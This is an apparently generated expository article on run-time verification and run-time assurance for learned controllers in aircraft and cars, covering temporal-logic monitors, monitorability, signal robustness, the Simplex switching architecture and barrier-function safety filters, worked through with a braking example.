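# Run-time assurance and run-time verification for untrusted machine-learning components

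## The problem of an untrusted component, and two ways to handle it at run time

An untrusted component is a part of a system that nobody has shown to be safe before use. Today it is often a learned model, such as a neural network that steers a drone or finds the edge of a road in a camera image. Run-time verification and run-time assurance are two ways to handle such a component, and both use a monitor that observes the system's behaviour while the system runs. Run-time verification checks that behaviour against a formally stated requirement and reports a verdict. Run-time assurance also intervenes when harm looks likely, by taking control away from the component or changing its output.

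Run-time verification grew out of computer science, particularly methods for proving programs correct. Run-time assurance comes from the control of aircraft, vehicles and robots. Machine learning has brought the two together because it produces components that perform well but do not fit the older methods of assurance. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) advise engineers not to treat a large model as the trusted core of a machine. In their design, a monitor oversees the learned controller, and a simpler, verified controller can take over.

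### Why a learned component resists the usual evidence

The difficulty is clearest in civil aviation, which has one of the most demanding procedures for trusting software. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers write down requirements, refine them into a design and then into code, and show at each step which requirement each piece of the design or code serves. This practice is called traceability. The tests also come from the requirements, and they have to show both that the software works and, as Cofer (2020) puts it in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, that there are no surprises.

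Structural coverage helps with the surprises by measuring how much of the code the tests have exercised. For the most critical software, the standard requires tests that drive every decision in the code, and every condition inside a decision, to each possible outcome. If a branch never runs when the engineers test the program against its requirements, either the tests have missed something or the code contains a function that nobody asked for, and the engineers have to find out which.

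A learned component breaks the traceability between requirements and code. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aerospace, rail and car industries, observes that data determine the behaviour of such a component, whereas instructions determine that of a classical program. A neural network contains weights, numbers that a training procedure adjusted until the outputs fitted the examples, and no individual weight implements a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) states that, in the standard's terms, the source code of such a system is the training process and the weights, and the requirements document specifies neither.

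The requirement itself is often missing. Goodloe points out in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that engineers tend to choose machine learning for tasks they do not know how to specify. They may have gigabytes of labelled bird photographs but no specification of a hummingbird. Without a specification, they have nothing to derive tests from and no independent rule for determining the right answer for a new photograph.

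The properties that engineers do know how to state tend to be narrow. Local robustness is the best known. Take a network N and an image x₀. The network is locally robust at x₀ if

for all x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ, N(x) = N(x₀),

which means that no image within a distance δ of x₀ gets a different label. The property matters, because changes too small for a person to notice can flip the label that a network gives. But a network that takes a cardinal for a hummingbird, and does so for every nearby image as well, satisfies it perfectly.

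Structural coverage also fails, because a typical neural network performs much the same multiplications and additions on every input. Different inputs take different paths through the branches of a conventional program, whereas a network's behaviour varies with the numbers in its calculations. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, note that a single test case can therefore yield 100% coverage. Researchers have proposed counting how many neurons the tests activate instead. Goodloe finds such targets easy to reach and not very meaningful, and Zheng and colleagues say that neural coverage gives limited evidence about the safety of the whole system.

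Unforeseen inputs are another problem. Cofer describes a demonstration in which a neural network guided an aircraft's steering by estimating the position of the taxiway centre line from camera images. The engineers trained one version only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, to provoke the kind of behaviour that a gap in the training data can cause. In service, engineers would not know where such gaps were, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) holds that no finite test set can certify correct behaviour across a large input space.

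Randomness is a smaller part of the problem than it may seem. A network with fixed weights and no random sampling step can be perfectly repeatable, but its engineers still lack grounds for inferring how it will behave on untested inputs from how it behaves on tested ones. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* counts non-deterministic output among the obstacles to certification, and for some systems it is one. Bezzecchi and colleagues answer that a trained model's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, and that it responds consistently to similar inputs. The claim about consistency is too strong, because tiny changes to an input can flip the label.

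A mathematical proof could supply that warrant, since it covers every input in a range. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reviews such proofs for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The tool Reluplex proved ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with network size. A later comparison of several tools found none that was both complete and scalable. The ACAS Xu networks are tiny compared with modern language and vision models, for which Zheng and colleagues report severe difficulties with scale and specification.

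The problem goes away in one favourable case, when the correct output is already known for every input in a finite list. Christensen and colleagues work with simplified collision-avoidance systems for which a very large table gives the correct advice at every point of a grid. They train a network to reproduce the table, compare the two at every grid point, and store each disagreement in a small extra table that overrides the network in flight. The combination is therefore correct at every grid point. In the best designs the network alone gets at least 97% of the entries right, and for the horizontal system the combination is almost a thousand times smaller than the original table. The method can't be used for a network that reads camera images, because there is no complete specification to compare it with and there are far too many possible images to list.

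Regulators have been cautious. Aviation grades software by the harm its failure could do, from level A (catastrophic) down. Christensen and colleagues report that applicants have shown that learned components can pass conventional assurance up to level C in selected uses. EASA will not accept learned components at levels A and B at first, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. In the United States, an early project with the Federal Aviation Administration concerned a small level D network that suggests cruising altitudes to a pilot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists ED-324, the planned industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition will cover only levels C and D. EASA's guidance is moving towards harder cases. The draft of its third concept paper covers reinforcement learning,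 in which a system learns by trial and error, and operations in which a human may not be present.

### Traces, monitors and fallback controllers

The evidence discussed so far comes from design time, before a system enters service, and aims to cover everything the system could ever do. Run-time evidence concerns only what the system does while in use. An aircraft taxiing to the runway follows one of an enormous number of possible paths, and checking that this path stays on the tarmac is a far smaller problem than checking that every path would. Run-time evidence also stays current when a component changes. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) notes that developers release new versions of learned components too often to recertify the full system each time.

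A trace is the sequence of events or states that one run produces. For the taxiing aircraft, it could be a list of positions and speeds recorded every fraction of a second. A monitor reads the trace as it grows and outputs a verdict, a score or an alarm. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. A monitor does not need a model of how the component works, so it can check a neural network as easily as a conventional program.

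Whether a run-time monitor can detect a violation depends on the property. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as "the aircraft never leaves the taxiway". Any violation happens at a definite moment, so a finite part of the trace can show it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as "the aircraft eventually reaches the runway". No finite part of a trace can show a violation of that property, because an aircraft that has stood still for an hour may still reach the runway later. Adding a deadline, as in "the aircraft reaches the runway within ten minutes", makes it a safety property, because a ten-minute trace can show a violation.

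A monitor can check only the part of the trace that has already happened. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, therefore gives it three possible verdicts: true, false, and a question mark when the observations so far don't settle the answer. For the property "never leaves the taxiway", the verdict remains a question mark as long as the aircraft keeps moving and stays on the taxiway.

A run-time monitor still needs a specification to check against. Goodloe contrasts an autopilot that must stay within a geofence, a boundary drawn on a map, with a classifier that must recognise bluebirds. A monitor can check the autopilot's position against the boundary, but it cannot check the classifier's output in the same way, because engineers have no formula for a bluebird. Run-time requirements therefore tend to cover what the whole machine does, such as where it is and how fast it moves, rather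 than whether each of the network's outputs is correct.

An alarm alone does not change the aircraft's path. To change it, the system needs a fallback controller, a simpler, trusted controller that takes over from the untrusted component but can do much less. In Cofer's taxiing demonstration, the safe alternatives are to slow down and to halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids some needless stops on the runway.

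The same arrangement works when the untrusted component is a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn of nearly 9 g in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

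With these terms in place, two working definitions are possible:

- Run-time verification is the checking of the current trace against a formally stated property while the system runs.
- Run-time assurance is an architecture that keeps a system safe by intervening when its monitor finds that the untrusted component may cause harm.

Usage is looser than this, and Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, remark that the literature uses the terms interchangeably.

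### A car and an obstacle

For example, a learned controller drives a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. It may accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the brakes slow the car at 5 m/s². Every 0.1 s, a monitor reads the gap to the obstacle and the car's speed. The trace is the list of these pairs, which starts with (100 m, 20 m/s) and (98 m, 20 m/s) if the controller holds its speed. We first assume that the readings are exact and that the brakes act at full force immediately.

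At a speed v and a braking rate b, the car needs a time v/b to stop, and its average speed over that time is v/2. The stopping distance is the product of the two:

v²/2b = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m.

The safety property is that the car never touches the obstacle, but it is less obvious what the monitor should check. A monitor that raises an alarm when the gap reaches zero reports the violation correctly, but only at the moment of the crash. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer avoid doing so. At a gap of 30 m, the car in the running example has not violated the property either, but it will still hit the obstacle at 10 m/s with the brakes fully on.

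A check at exactly 40 m leaves no margin for the roughly two metres the car covers between readings, during which the controller can also accelerate. The designer cannot simply choose a very large margin, because a car that brakes 300 m before every obstacle would avoid hitting them but be of little use in a city.

The system must also respond when the check fails. The monitor could warn a driver, who needs time to react. The system could switch to a fallback controller that brakes as hard as it can, but it would then need a rule for when, if ever, to return control to the learned controller. Or it could keep using the learned controller and correct only dangerous commands, for instance by blocking further acceleration. The choice of response affects how early the check has to fail.

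Researchers disagree about which part of this set-up matters most. Some consider formal monitoring the sound core because it gives a precise verdict on a precisely stated property. Others argue that only intervention gives safety, since a correct verdict does not by itself stop a car. Still others treat the two as one activity, in which a single mechanism handles both the check and the response.

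## The case for run-time verification

The first argument for making formal monitoring central is that a monitor needs only a formula and the trace of one run. To prove a learned controller safe before use, engineers need a model of the controller and its surroundings, and a tool that can search everything the two might do together.

In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart describe this as a difference between two mathematical problems. Model checking, the automated search through all behaviours of a system model, has to establish that every trace is one that the property allows. Run-time verification only has to establish whether a single trace is allowed, which takes far less computation in most logics. The monitor also reads the same list of gaps and speeds regardless of the size of the network that drives the car.

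*A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (Leucker, 2025) calls run-time verification a black-box technique and model checking a white-box one. This is a large advantage for learned components because the monitor depends only on the property, so developers can retrain the network without changing the monitor or any proof about it. By contrast, the Reluplex proofs for ACAS Xu held only for networks with specific weights.

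Treating the component as a black box also limits what a monitor can show. A model checker can show that a loop may repeat forever by finding that the system can return to an earlier state. A monitor can't show this by recording the same gap and speed twice, because the trace contains only a few variables and the rest of the system may have changed in the meantime.

### How a formula becomes a monitor

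Engineers often write the properties in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for reasoning about programs in 1977. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic:

- G p: p holds now and at every later step.
- F p: p holds now or at some later step.
- X p: p holds at the next step.
- p U q: q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.

Suppose a learned controller must not send a command until the car's sensors have passed a self-test. The formula for this requirement is ¬command U ready, where ¬ means "not". Bauer and colleagues work through a formula of the same form for the rule that no parallel thread in a C++ program should start before the program has finished initialising.

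LTL formulas describe infinite traces, but a monitor only ever has a finite beginning, u. The three verdicts introduced earlier therefore get their exact meaning from the ways in which u could continue. For a formula φ, the verdict is

- true, if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ;
- false, if no infinite continuation of u satisfies φ;
- ? in all other cases.

The construction of Bauer and colleagues accounts for the infinitely many continuations in advance, in six steps, because it is impossible to try them all while a car is moving.

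1. Write down φ and its negation ¬φ.
2. Translate each into a Büchi automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads an infinite trace and accepts it if some path through the machine visits an accepting state infinitely often. One automaton accepts exactly the traces that satisfy φ, and the other exactly those that violate it.
3. For each state of each automaton, compute whether the automaton could still accept some infinite trace from there. A standard graph search does this in linear time.
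4. Turn both into automata for finite traces, with the states that passed this test as the accepting ones. The automaton for φ now accepts u exactly when some continuation satisfies φ, and the automaton for ¬φ accepts u exactly when some continuation violates φ.
5. Make both automata deterministic, so that each finite trace leads to a single state.
6. Run the two side by side. Output false if the automaton for φ rejects, true if the automaton for ¬φ rejects, and ? if both accept. Then merge any states that behave identically.

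For the self-test rule, the result has only three states:

| Trace so far | Can a continuation satisfy the rule? | Can a continuation violate it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither event yet | yes | yes | ? |
| Self-test passed before any command | yes | no | true |
| Command sent before the self-test passed | no | yes | false |

Bauer and colleagues prove that the monitor's output matches the definition for every formula and every finite trace. The monitor therefore reports a violation at the first step after which no continuation of the run can satisfy the formula. No smaller deterministic monitor gives the same verdicts.

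Most of the computation goes into building the monitor. Steps 2 and 5 can each increase the size exponentially, so in the worst case the monitor's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. To check whether this matters in practice, Bauer and colleagues took 97 LTL formulas from a well-known collection of real specifications. Of these, 54 gave a useful monitor, and the number of states was in the same range as the length of the formula. Once built, such a monitor needs little more than a table lookup at each step.

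### Good, bad and ugly prefixes

The other 43 formulas gave a monitor with a single state that outputs ? for ever. The reason lies in the formulas, and it needs three more definitions. A prefix is a finite beginning of a trace. For a given property, a prefix is

- good, if every infinite continuation satisfies the property;
- bad, if every infinite continuation violates it;
- ugly, if no finite extension of it is either good or bad.

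After an ugly prefix, the monitor can be switched off because no finite continuation will allow it to reach a verdict. A property is monitorable if it has no ugly prefix, that is, if every finite trace u has a finite continuation v such that uv is good or bad. Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, credits Pnueli and Zaks with the first formal version of this definition, which applied to a property together with a particular trace.

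The self-test rule is monitorable. The verdict is ? until the self-test passes, which makes the prefix good, or an early command occurs, which makes it bad. An undecided prefix is therefore not necessarily ugly. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) makes this distinction with the general formula p U q.

Suppose a car sometimes asks its driver to take over, and every request must eventually get an answer: G(request → F answer). After any finite trace u, the run satisfies the formula if the driver answers at every step from then on, and violates it if the car makes another request and the driver never responds. Because both continuations are possible, u is neither good nor bad. The same is true of every extension of u, so u is ugly. Every finite trace, including the empty one, is therefore ugly for this property, and no monitor can ever reach a verdict on it.

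Adding a deadline makes the formula monitorable, as it did for the taxiing aircraft. If the driver must answer within ten seconds, a request followed by ten seconds of silence is a bad prefix. However, engineers cannot always tell whether a formula is monitorable by looking at it. Bauer proves that deciding this for an LTL formula is PSPACE-complete, and no efficient general method is known for such problems.

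Some engineers will still want to monitor open requests without setting a deadline. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, split the inconclusive verdict into "possibly true" and "possibly false". Their monitor outputs "possibly false" while a request is open and returns to "possibly true" when the answer arrives. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2011), in *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?*, similarly object that, for the requirement "either p is always true or q is eventually true", the three-valued scheme gives the same "don't know" to a run that has kept p true and to one in which p has just failed and q has not yet occurred. The finer verdicts give an operator more information, but they can change at the next event, so they can't support a lasting claim about the run.

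A monitor may also miss some violations of a monitorable requirement. For example, the requirement that an aircraft never leaves the taxiway and eventually reaches the runway is monitorable in Pnueli and Zaks's sense, because the monitor could report a violation if the aircraft left the taxiway at any point. But if the aircraft stops on the taxiway for ever, it violates the requirement and the monitor never reports it. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, by Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, discusses a similar formula and notes that it is not monitorable under several other published definitions. The paper suggests treating monitorability as a spectrum, on which more properties qualify as engineers require less of the monitor.

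A monitor must be sound for the property it checks, meaning that it accepts only runs that satisfy the property and rejects only runs that violate it. Completeness would require a verdict on every run. Aceto and colleagues show that, if finite runs count as well as infinite ones, a sound monitor can be complete only for a property that every run satisfies or that none does. The empty trace is itself a run, so a complete monitor would have to give a verdict before the first event, and because verdicts are final, that verdict would apply to every run. For safety properties, though, a sound monitor can reject every run that violates the property. Soundness together with the detection of every violation is the strongest useful combination for the requirements in this field, most of which forbid something.

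### Measuring the margin

A car's gap and speed are numbers, and a verdict of true, false or ? does not show how close they are to a limit. Signal temporal logic (STL) extends LTL to continuous signals and explicit time limits. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) traces STL to Maler and Nickovic in 2004. For example, an STL formula can require the gap to stay above 10 m for the next five seconds.

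STL also has a second way to evaluate a formula, which gives a number instead of a verdict. This number is the robustness value, ρ. In the version that *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes as the most common in testing and monitoring, the rules are simple:

- for "x is above c", ρ = x − c;
- for "not φ", change the sign of φ's value;
- for "φ and ψ", take the smaller of the two values, and for "φ or ψ" the larger;
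- for "always φ", take the smallest value over the period, and for "eventually φ" the largest.

A positive robustness value means that the run satisfies the formula, a negative value means that the run violates it, and zero is inconclusive. The size of the number measures the margin. If the gap falls from 30 m to 13 m and then grows again, the requirement "always above 10 m" has a robustness of 3 m, because the smallest margin during the run determines the result.

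In 2009, Fainekos and Pappas gave this margin a precise meaning as a distance from violation. Any signal that stays closer to the observed one than the robustness value gets the same verdict, so the verdict holds even with measurement error, as long as the error is smaller than that value. For example, if the recorded gap never fell below 13 m and the sensor is always accurate to within 2 m, the true gap never fell below 11 m and the 10 m limit was not violated.

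*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) applies the same idea to embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents what a camera sees. Its basic statements compare a distance between embeddings with a threshold. In one worked example, the threshold is 0.409 and the margins at four successive steps are 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and −0.019. The value for "always" is the smallest margin, −0.019, which is negative, so the run violates the requirement. The margin shrank at each step before the violation, which a true-or-false monitor would not have shown. The approach makes it partly possible to monitor things that nobody has a formula for, such as Goodloe's hummingbird, but the monitor then relies on a learned representation too.

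*mstlo* (2026), a tool for monitoring STL while a system runs, has several modes for reporting on a formula about the next five seconds. In delayed mode, the monitor waits until it has all five seconds of data. In eager mode, it reports as soon as the outcome is certain, so a gap of 9 m after one second immediately produces a result of false. Another mode works on partial traces and gives an interval that must contain the final robustness value.

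### The guarantee and its assumptions

Run-time verification guarantees soundness about the observed trace. If the formula expresses the requirement, the trace accurately records what happened, and the monitor program is correct, then a verdict of true or false is right and stays right however the run continues. This guarantee does not depend on the learned component's training data or weights.

Engineers have to justify the formula themselves, because a monitor checks only whether the system satisfies it. A stopping distance of 40 m at 20 m/s assumes that the brakes slow the car at 5 m/s². If a wet road reduces this to 3 m/s², the car needs about 67 m. A monitor that uses the dry-road figure would still report no violation at a gap of 50 m.

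Run-time verification also usually makes the strong assumption that the monitor can observe everything relevant (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2019). In *Safe AI*, which uses an emergency braking system as its running example, Rueß and Burton (2022) list ways in which sensors fall short of this. Lens flare can distort a camera image, and a manhole cover can produce a false radar reflection. If the monitor and the controller rely on the same learned vision system, an error in that system can corrupt the input to both at once.

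Engineers have more control over the correctness of the monitor program than over the other assumptions. The theorem of Bauer and colleagues covers their construction, but a programmer or a compiler can still introduce errors when turning it into code. Copilot, an open-source framework that NASA maintains, addresses this problem separately for each monitor. An engineer describes the property in terms of streams of values, such as the successive gaps and speeds, using a small language embedded in Haskell. Copilot then generates a C program that uses fixed memory and does a bounded amount of work at each step. The braking property needs a single comparison between two streams.

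A companion tool to Copilot, developed by Galois and NASA, checks the compiled monitor against its original description. It uses symbolic execution, which treats the inputs as unknowns and so covers all their possible values at once. The tool proves that the monitor and the description start in matching states, and that one step from any pair of matching states raises the same alarms and leads to another matching pair. By induction, they agree on traces of any length. An engineer could not give a similar proof for a large learned controller because, unlike the small monitor, it has no complete description to compare it with. R2U2, a tool comparable to Copilot, can also run its monitors on a reconfigurable chip, apart from the software they observe.

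The guarantee covers one run, with a partial exception for concurrent systems. In a car, one process may handle camera images while another reads the radar, and the order of their events in the trace may depend only on timing. If two events are independent, observing one order shows that the other was also possible. Leucker uses a logic in which formulas cannot distinguish between such orders, so a single verdict holds for all of them. In the worst case, however, this requires a much larger monitor, whose size can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials as "until" operators are nested more deeply. The verdict still does not cover runs in which the controller makes a different decision.

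### Correct verdicts in the braking example

For the car approaching an obstacle at 20 m/s, the most direct formula is G(gap > 0). Without a model of the car, a monitor for this formula outputs ? until impact.

A more useful formula compares the gap with the stopping distance: G(gap > v²/2b). Suppose that the gap is 40.5 m at one reading, half a metre more than the car needs to stop. The learned controller then accelerates at 2 m/s² until the next reading. In that tenth of a second the car covers

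20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 m

and its speed rises to 20.2 m/s. The two readings compare as follows.

| | First reading | 0.1 s later |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 40.50 m | 38.49 m |
| Speed | 20.0 m/s | 20.2 m/s |
| Stopping distance | 40.00 m | 40.80 m |
| Robustness of "gap above zero" | +40.50 m | +38.49 m |
| Robustness of "gap exceeds stopping distance" | +0.50 m | −2.31 m |

The second monitor now outputs false. Even if the car brakes fully from this instant, its speed at the obstacle will be

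√(20.2² − 2 × 5 × 38.49) ≈ 4.8 m/s,

or about 17 km/h. The verdict comes some three seconds before the impact, and it is correct. The first monitor is correct as well, since the car has not yet hit anything. Its robustness value is still a comfortable 38.49 m, because that number measures the distance to the obstacle and takes no account of whether the car can stop. Neither verdict prevents the crash.

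Building knowledge about the car into the first monitor would let it detect a violation earlier, but still too late to prevent the collision. Cimatti and colleagues build such assumptions into their monitors, observing that engineers almost always know something about the system they monitor, for example from design models. With the braking limit built in, the monitor could exclude every continuation in which the car stops faster than its brakes allow. It would then output false for "gap above zero" at 38.49 m instead of at the impact. But false means that no remaining continuation satisfies the property, so for the property people care about, that verdict can only come once the harm has happened or become unavoidable.

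Fisman and Sudit (2025), in *Runtime Consultants*, respond to this problem with a device that runs alongside the system like a monitor but also recommends the next action. Like a navigation system, it recalculates if its advice is not followed. For many kinds of objective, it needs only constant time per step. It does not force the system to follow its advice, so the learned controller could still accelerate.

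Defenders of run-time verification can reply that the formula is at fault. A stricter formula, with enough margin for everything the controller can do before the next reading, would become false while the car could still stop. This reply is sound, and the monitor's verdict would still be exact. But the right margin depends on how often the monitor reads the sensors, how hard the controller can accelerate, and how quickly something other than the controller can apply the brakes.

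## The case for run-time assurance

A larger margin prevents a collision only if something brakes the car when the margin runs out. Supporters of run-time assurance therefore prioritize the authority to intervene. Hobbs and colleagues call the ability to alter unsafe commands the critical feature of these systems. *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues, 2013) describes a safe fallback mechanism as the core of run-time assurance. It credits the original concept to Barron Associates and Lockheed Martin, which developed it for advanced flight control in the early 2000s.

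The monitor is still necessary on this view, but its verdict is useful only while the fallback controller can act on it. For the car, the right check is a single inequality between the gap and the speed, which can be written without temporal logic. The hard part is finding the inequality and proving that the intervention then works.

### The Simplex architecture

The most common design is the Simplex architecture, which connects the untrusted controller, the fallback controller and the monitor through a switching rule that decides which controller acts. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presents it as a way to replace control software while the system runs, and demonstrates it on a machine for a standard semiconductor manufacturing process.

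Lui Sha, one of the designers, generalised the idea in a 2001 article called "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of engineers who have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or change items, and then check that the result is in order, which takes much less work than sorting. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, whether the fast result comes from a program or a person.

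Control is harder to check than sorting because there is often no test for a correct steering command. Sha's method checks where the command would lead. The system rejects any command that might take it beyond what the fallback controller can handle, and accepts every other command without proof that it is correct. The Boeing 777 works on a similar principle. Its normal flight controller was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can manage.

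A second copy of the untrusted controller would not be an adequate fallback. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that plain redundancy remains vulnerable to correlated faults and design faults, which are common in learned components. Two networks trained on the same data may well miss the same obstacle.

### Recoverable states and the invariant

A state is recoverable if the fallback controller, acting alone from then on, keeps the system safe forever. Let R be the set of all recoverable states. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues call this set the recoverable region in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (2025). If the fallback's commands depend only on the current state, two facts follow from the definition.

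1. Every state in R is safe, because "for ever" includes the present moment.
2. The fallback controller never takes the system out of R. If it starts from a state x in R and later reaches y, then everything after y belongs to a run that is safe throughout, so y is in R as well.

At each check, the switching rule lets the untrusted component act only if every state the system could reach under its control before the next check is in R. Otherwise, the fallback controller acts until the next check. If the system starts in R, this rule keeps it in R permanently.

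The proof is by induction on the checks. The system is in R at the first check by assumption. Suppose it is in R at some check. If the rule lets the untrusted component act, every state the component could reach before the next check is in R, so the system stays in R whatever the component does. If the rule selects the fallback controller, the system stays in R by fact 2. Either way, it is in R up to and including the next check. The system is therefore always in R, and by fact 1 it is always safe.

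The proof assumes nothing about the untrusted component except the limits of what it could do before the next check. A larger network, retraining or a deliberate attempt to crash the car does not invalidate the proof. Run-time verification is similarly independent of the component, but its guarantee is about the verdict, while run-time assurance gives a guarantee about the car itself.

Engineers still have to find R, which is difficult for a complex machine. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that they have to design a new switching rule for each use case. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two approaches. Engineers can calculate a set of recoverable states in advance, which leaves little to compute in operation but becomes intractable for systems with many variables. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback manoeuvre at run time. A finite simulation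 is enough if it ends in a state known to be safe indefinitely, such as a car at rest or an aeroplane on a holding circle. But the prediction becomes more sensitive to noise as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

To calculate R in advance, Yang, Islam and colleagues use barrier certificates, functions whose values prove that the system cannot cross from one region into another. Such methods usually find only part of R, which is safe but makes the fallback controller take over more often than necessary. Maderbacher and colleagues reduce these unnecessary takeovers by enlarging the known part of R during operation. When the untrusted controller proposes a command that would leave the known part, the fallback takes over and a verification tool analyses the state the command would have led to. If the tool proves that the fallback could have recovered from that state, it adds the state to the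 known part, and later commands that lead there are allowed. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, instead choose among several fallback controllers at run time, so that the untrusted controller can use a larger region.

### The switching rule for the car

For the car, a state is recoverable if the gap is larger than the stopping distance v²/2b. As before, the brakes decelerate the car at b = 5 m/s², the learned controller accelerates it at up to a = 2 m/s², and readings are T = 0.1 s apart.

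The worst thing that the controller can do before the next reading is to accelerate as hard as possible for the whole interval. The car then covers vT + aT²/2 and reaches a speed of v + aT, from which it needs (v + aT)²/2b to stop. The controller may therefore act only if the gap is larger than

vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/2b.

At 20 m/s, this is

2 + 0.01 + 20.2²/10 = 2.01 + 40.80 = 42.8 m.

The threshold is 2.8 m more than the stopping distance of 40 m because the car may travel 2.01 m before anything can brake it, and the extra 0.2 m/s of speed adds 0.80 m to the braking distance. Checking the end of the interval is enough, because the margin shrinks steadily while the car accelerates.

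In the earlier example, the learned controller made a crash inevitable by accelerating at a gap of 40.5 m. Under the switching rule, it would not have been in control at that point. If the car holds 20 m/s, two consecutive readings are 44 m and 42 m. The learned controller may still act at 44 m, but at 42 m the fallback controller brakes and the car stops 2 m short of the obstacle. Even if the learned controller had accelerated between these two readings, the car would have stopped 1.2 m short.

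A monitor that receives each command before it takes effect can intervene a little later. Hobbs and colleagues describe algorithms that predict the next state under the actual command and test only that state. If the command is to hold a steady speed, a gap of 2 + 40 = 42 m is enough.

A moving obstacle requires more room. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) contains a formal proof for a robot among obstacles that may approach at up to V. The robot takes time v/b to brake, and the obstacle can travel Vv/b in that time. If an obstacle could approach the car at 5 m/s, this adds 20 m to the 40 m stopping distance.

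The rule also determines when the learned controller regains control. As the car brakes from a gap of 42 m, it keeps its margin of 2 m over the stopping distance, while the required margin shrinks with the speed. After 1.2 s, at 14 m/s and a gap of 21.6 m, the rule lets the learned controller act again. If it accelerates, the fallback has to brake at the next reading. The car remains safe, but the ride would be uncomfortable. Hobbs and colleagues call abrupt changes of this kind chatter and warn that they can also wear out the actuators, the devices that carry out the commands. One remedy is to latch the fallback, which means keeping it in control until a separate release condition holds.

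### Safety filters

A safety filter avoids the abrupt handover by changing an unsafe command to a nearby safe one. It passes the untrusted controller's other commands through unchanged. The usual version uses a control barrier function, which Ames, Xu and colleagues developed with cars in mind (*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, 2016).

The designer chooses a function h of the state that is zero or positive exactly on the set in which the system should remain. The filter then allows only commands for which

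dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. (The general theory allows other increasing functions of h in place of γh.) The margin h may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it. It therefore stays at or above h(0)e^(−γt) and never becomes negative.

Many commands may satisfy the condition, and the filter picks the one closest to what the controller asked for. If the controller requests u₀, the filter solves

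minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh and the limits of the actuators.

In the systems that Ames and colleagues consider, the command enters dh/dt linearly, so this problem is a quadratic program, which has a squared objective and linear constraints. A computer can solve a small one many times a second. If the controller's request already satisfies the constraints, the solution is that request.

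For the car, the margin is h = gap − v²/2b and the command u is the acceleration. The gap shrinks at a rate v, and the stopping distance changes at a rate vu/b, so that

dh/dt = −v(1 + u/b).

The condition then becomes a limit on the acceleration:

u ≤ b(γh/v − 1).

Suppose the learned controller requests an acceleration of 2 m/s² when the car is travelling at 20 m/s. The three middle columns of the following table give the car's actual acceleration under a gradual filter, a later-acting filter and a Simplex switch.

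| Gap | Filter, γ = 1 per second | Filter, γ = 5 per second | Simplex switch | Margin h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 2 | 2 | 2 | 30 m |
| 60 m | 0 | 2 | 2 | 20 m |
| 50 m | −2.5 | 2 | 2 | 10 m |
| 44 m | −4 | 0 | 2 | 4 m |
| 42 m | −4.5 | −2.5 | −5 | 2 m |

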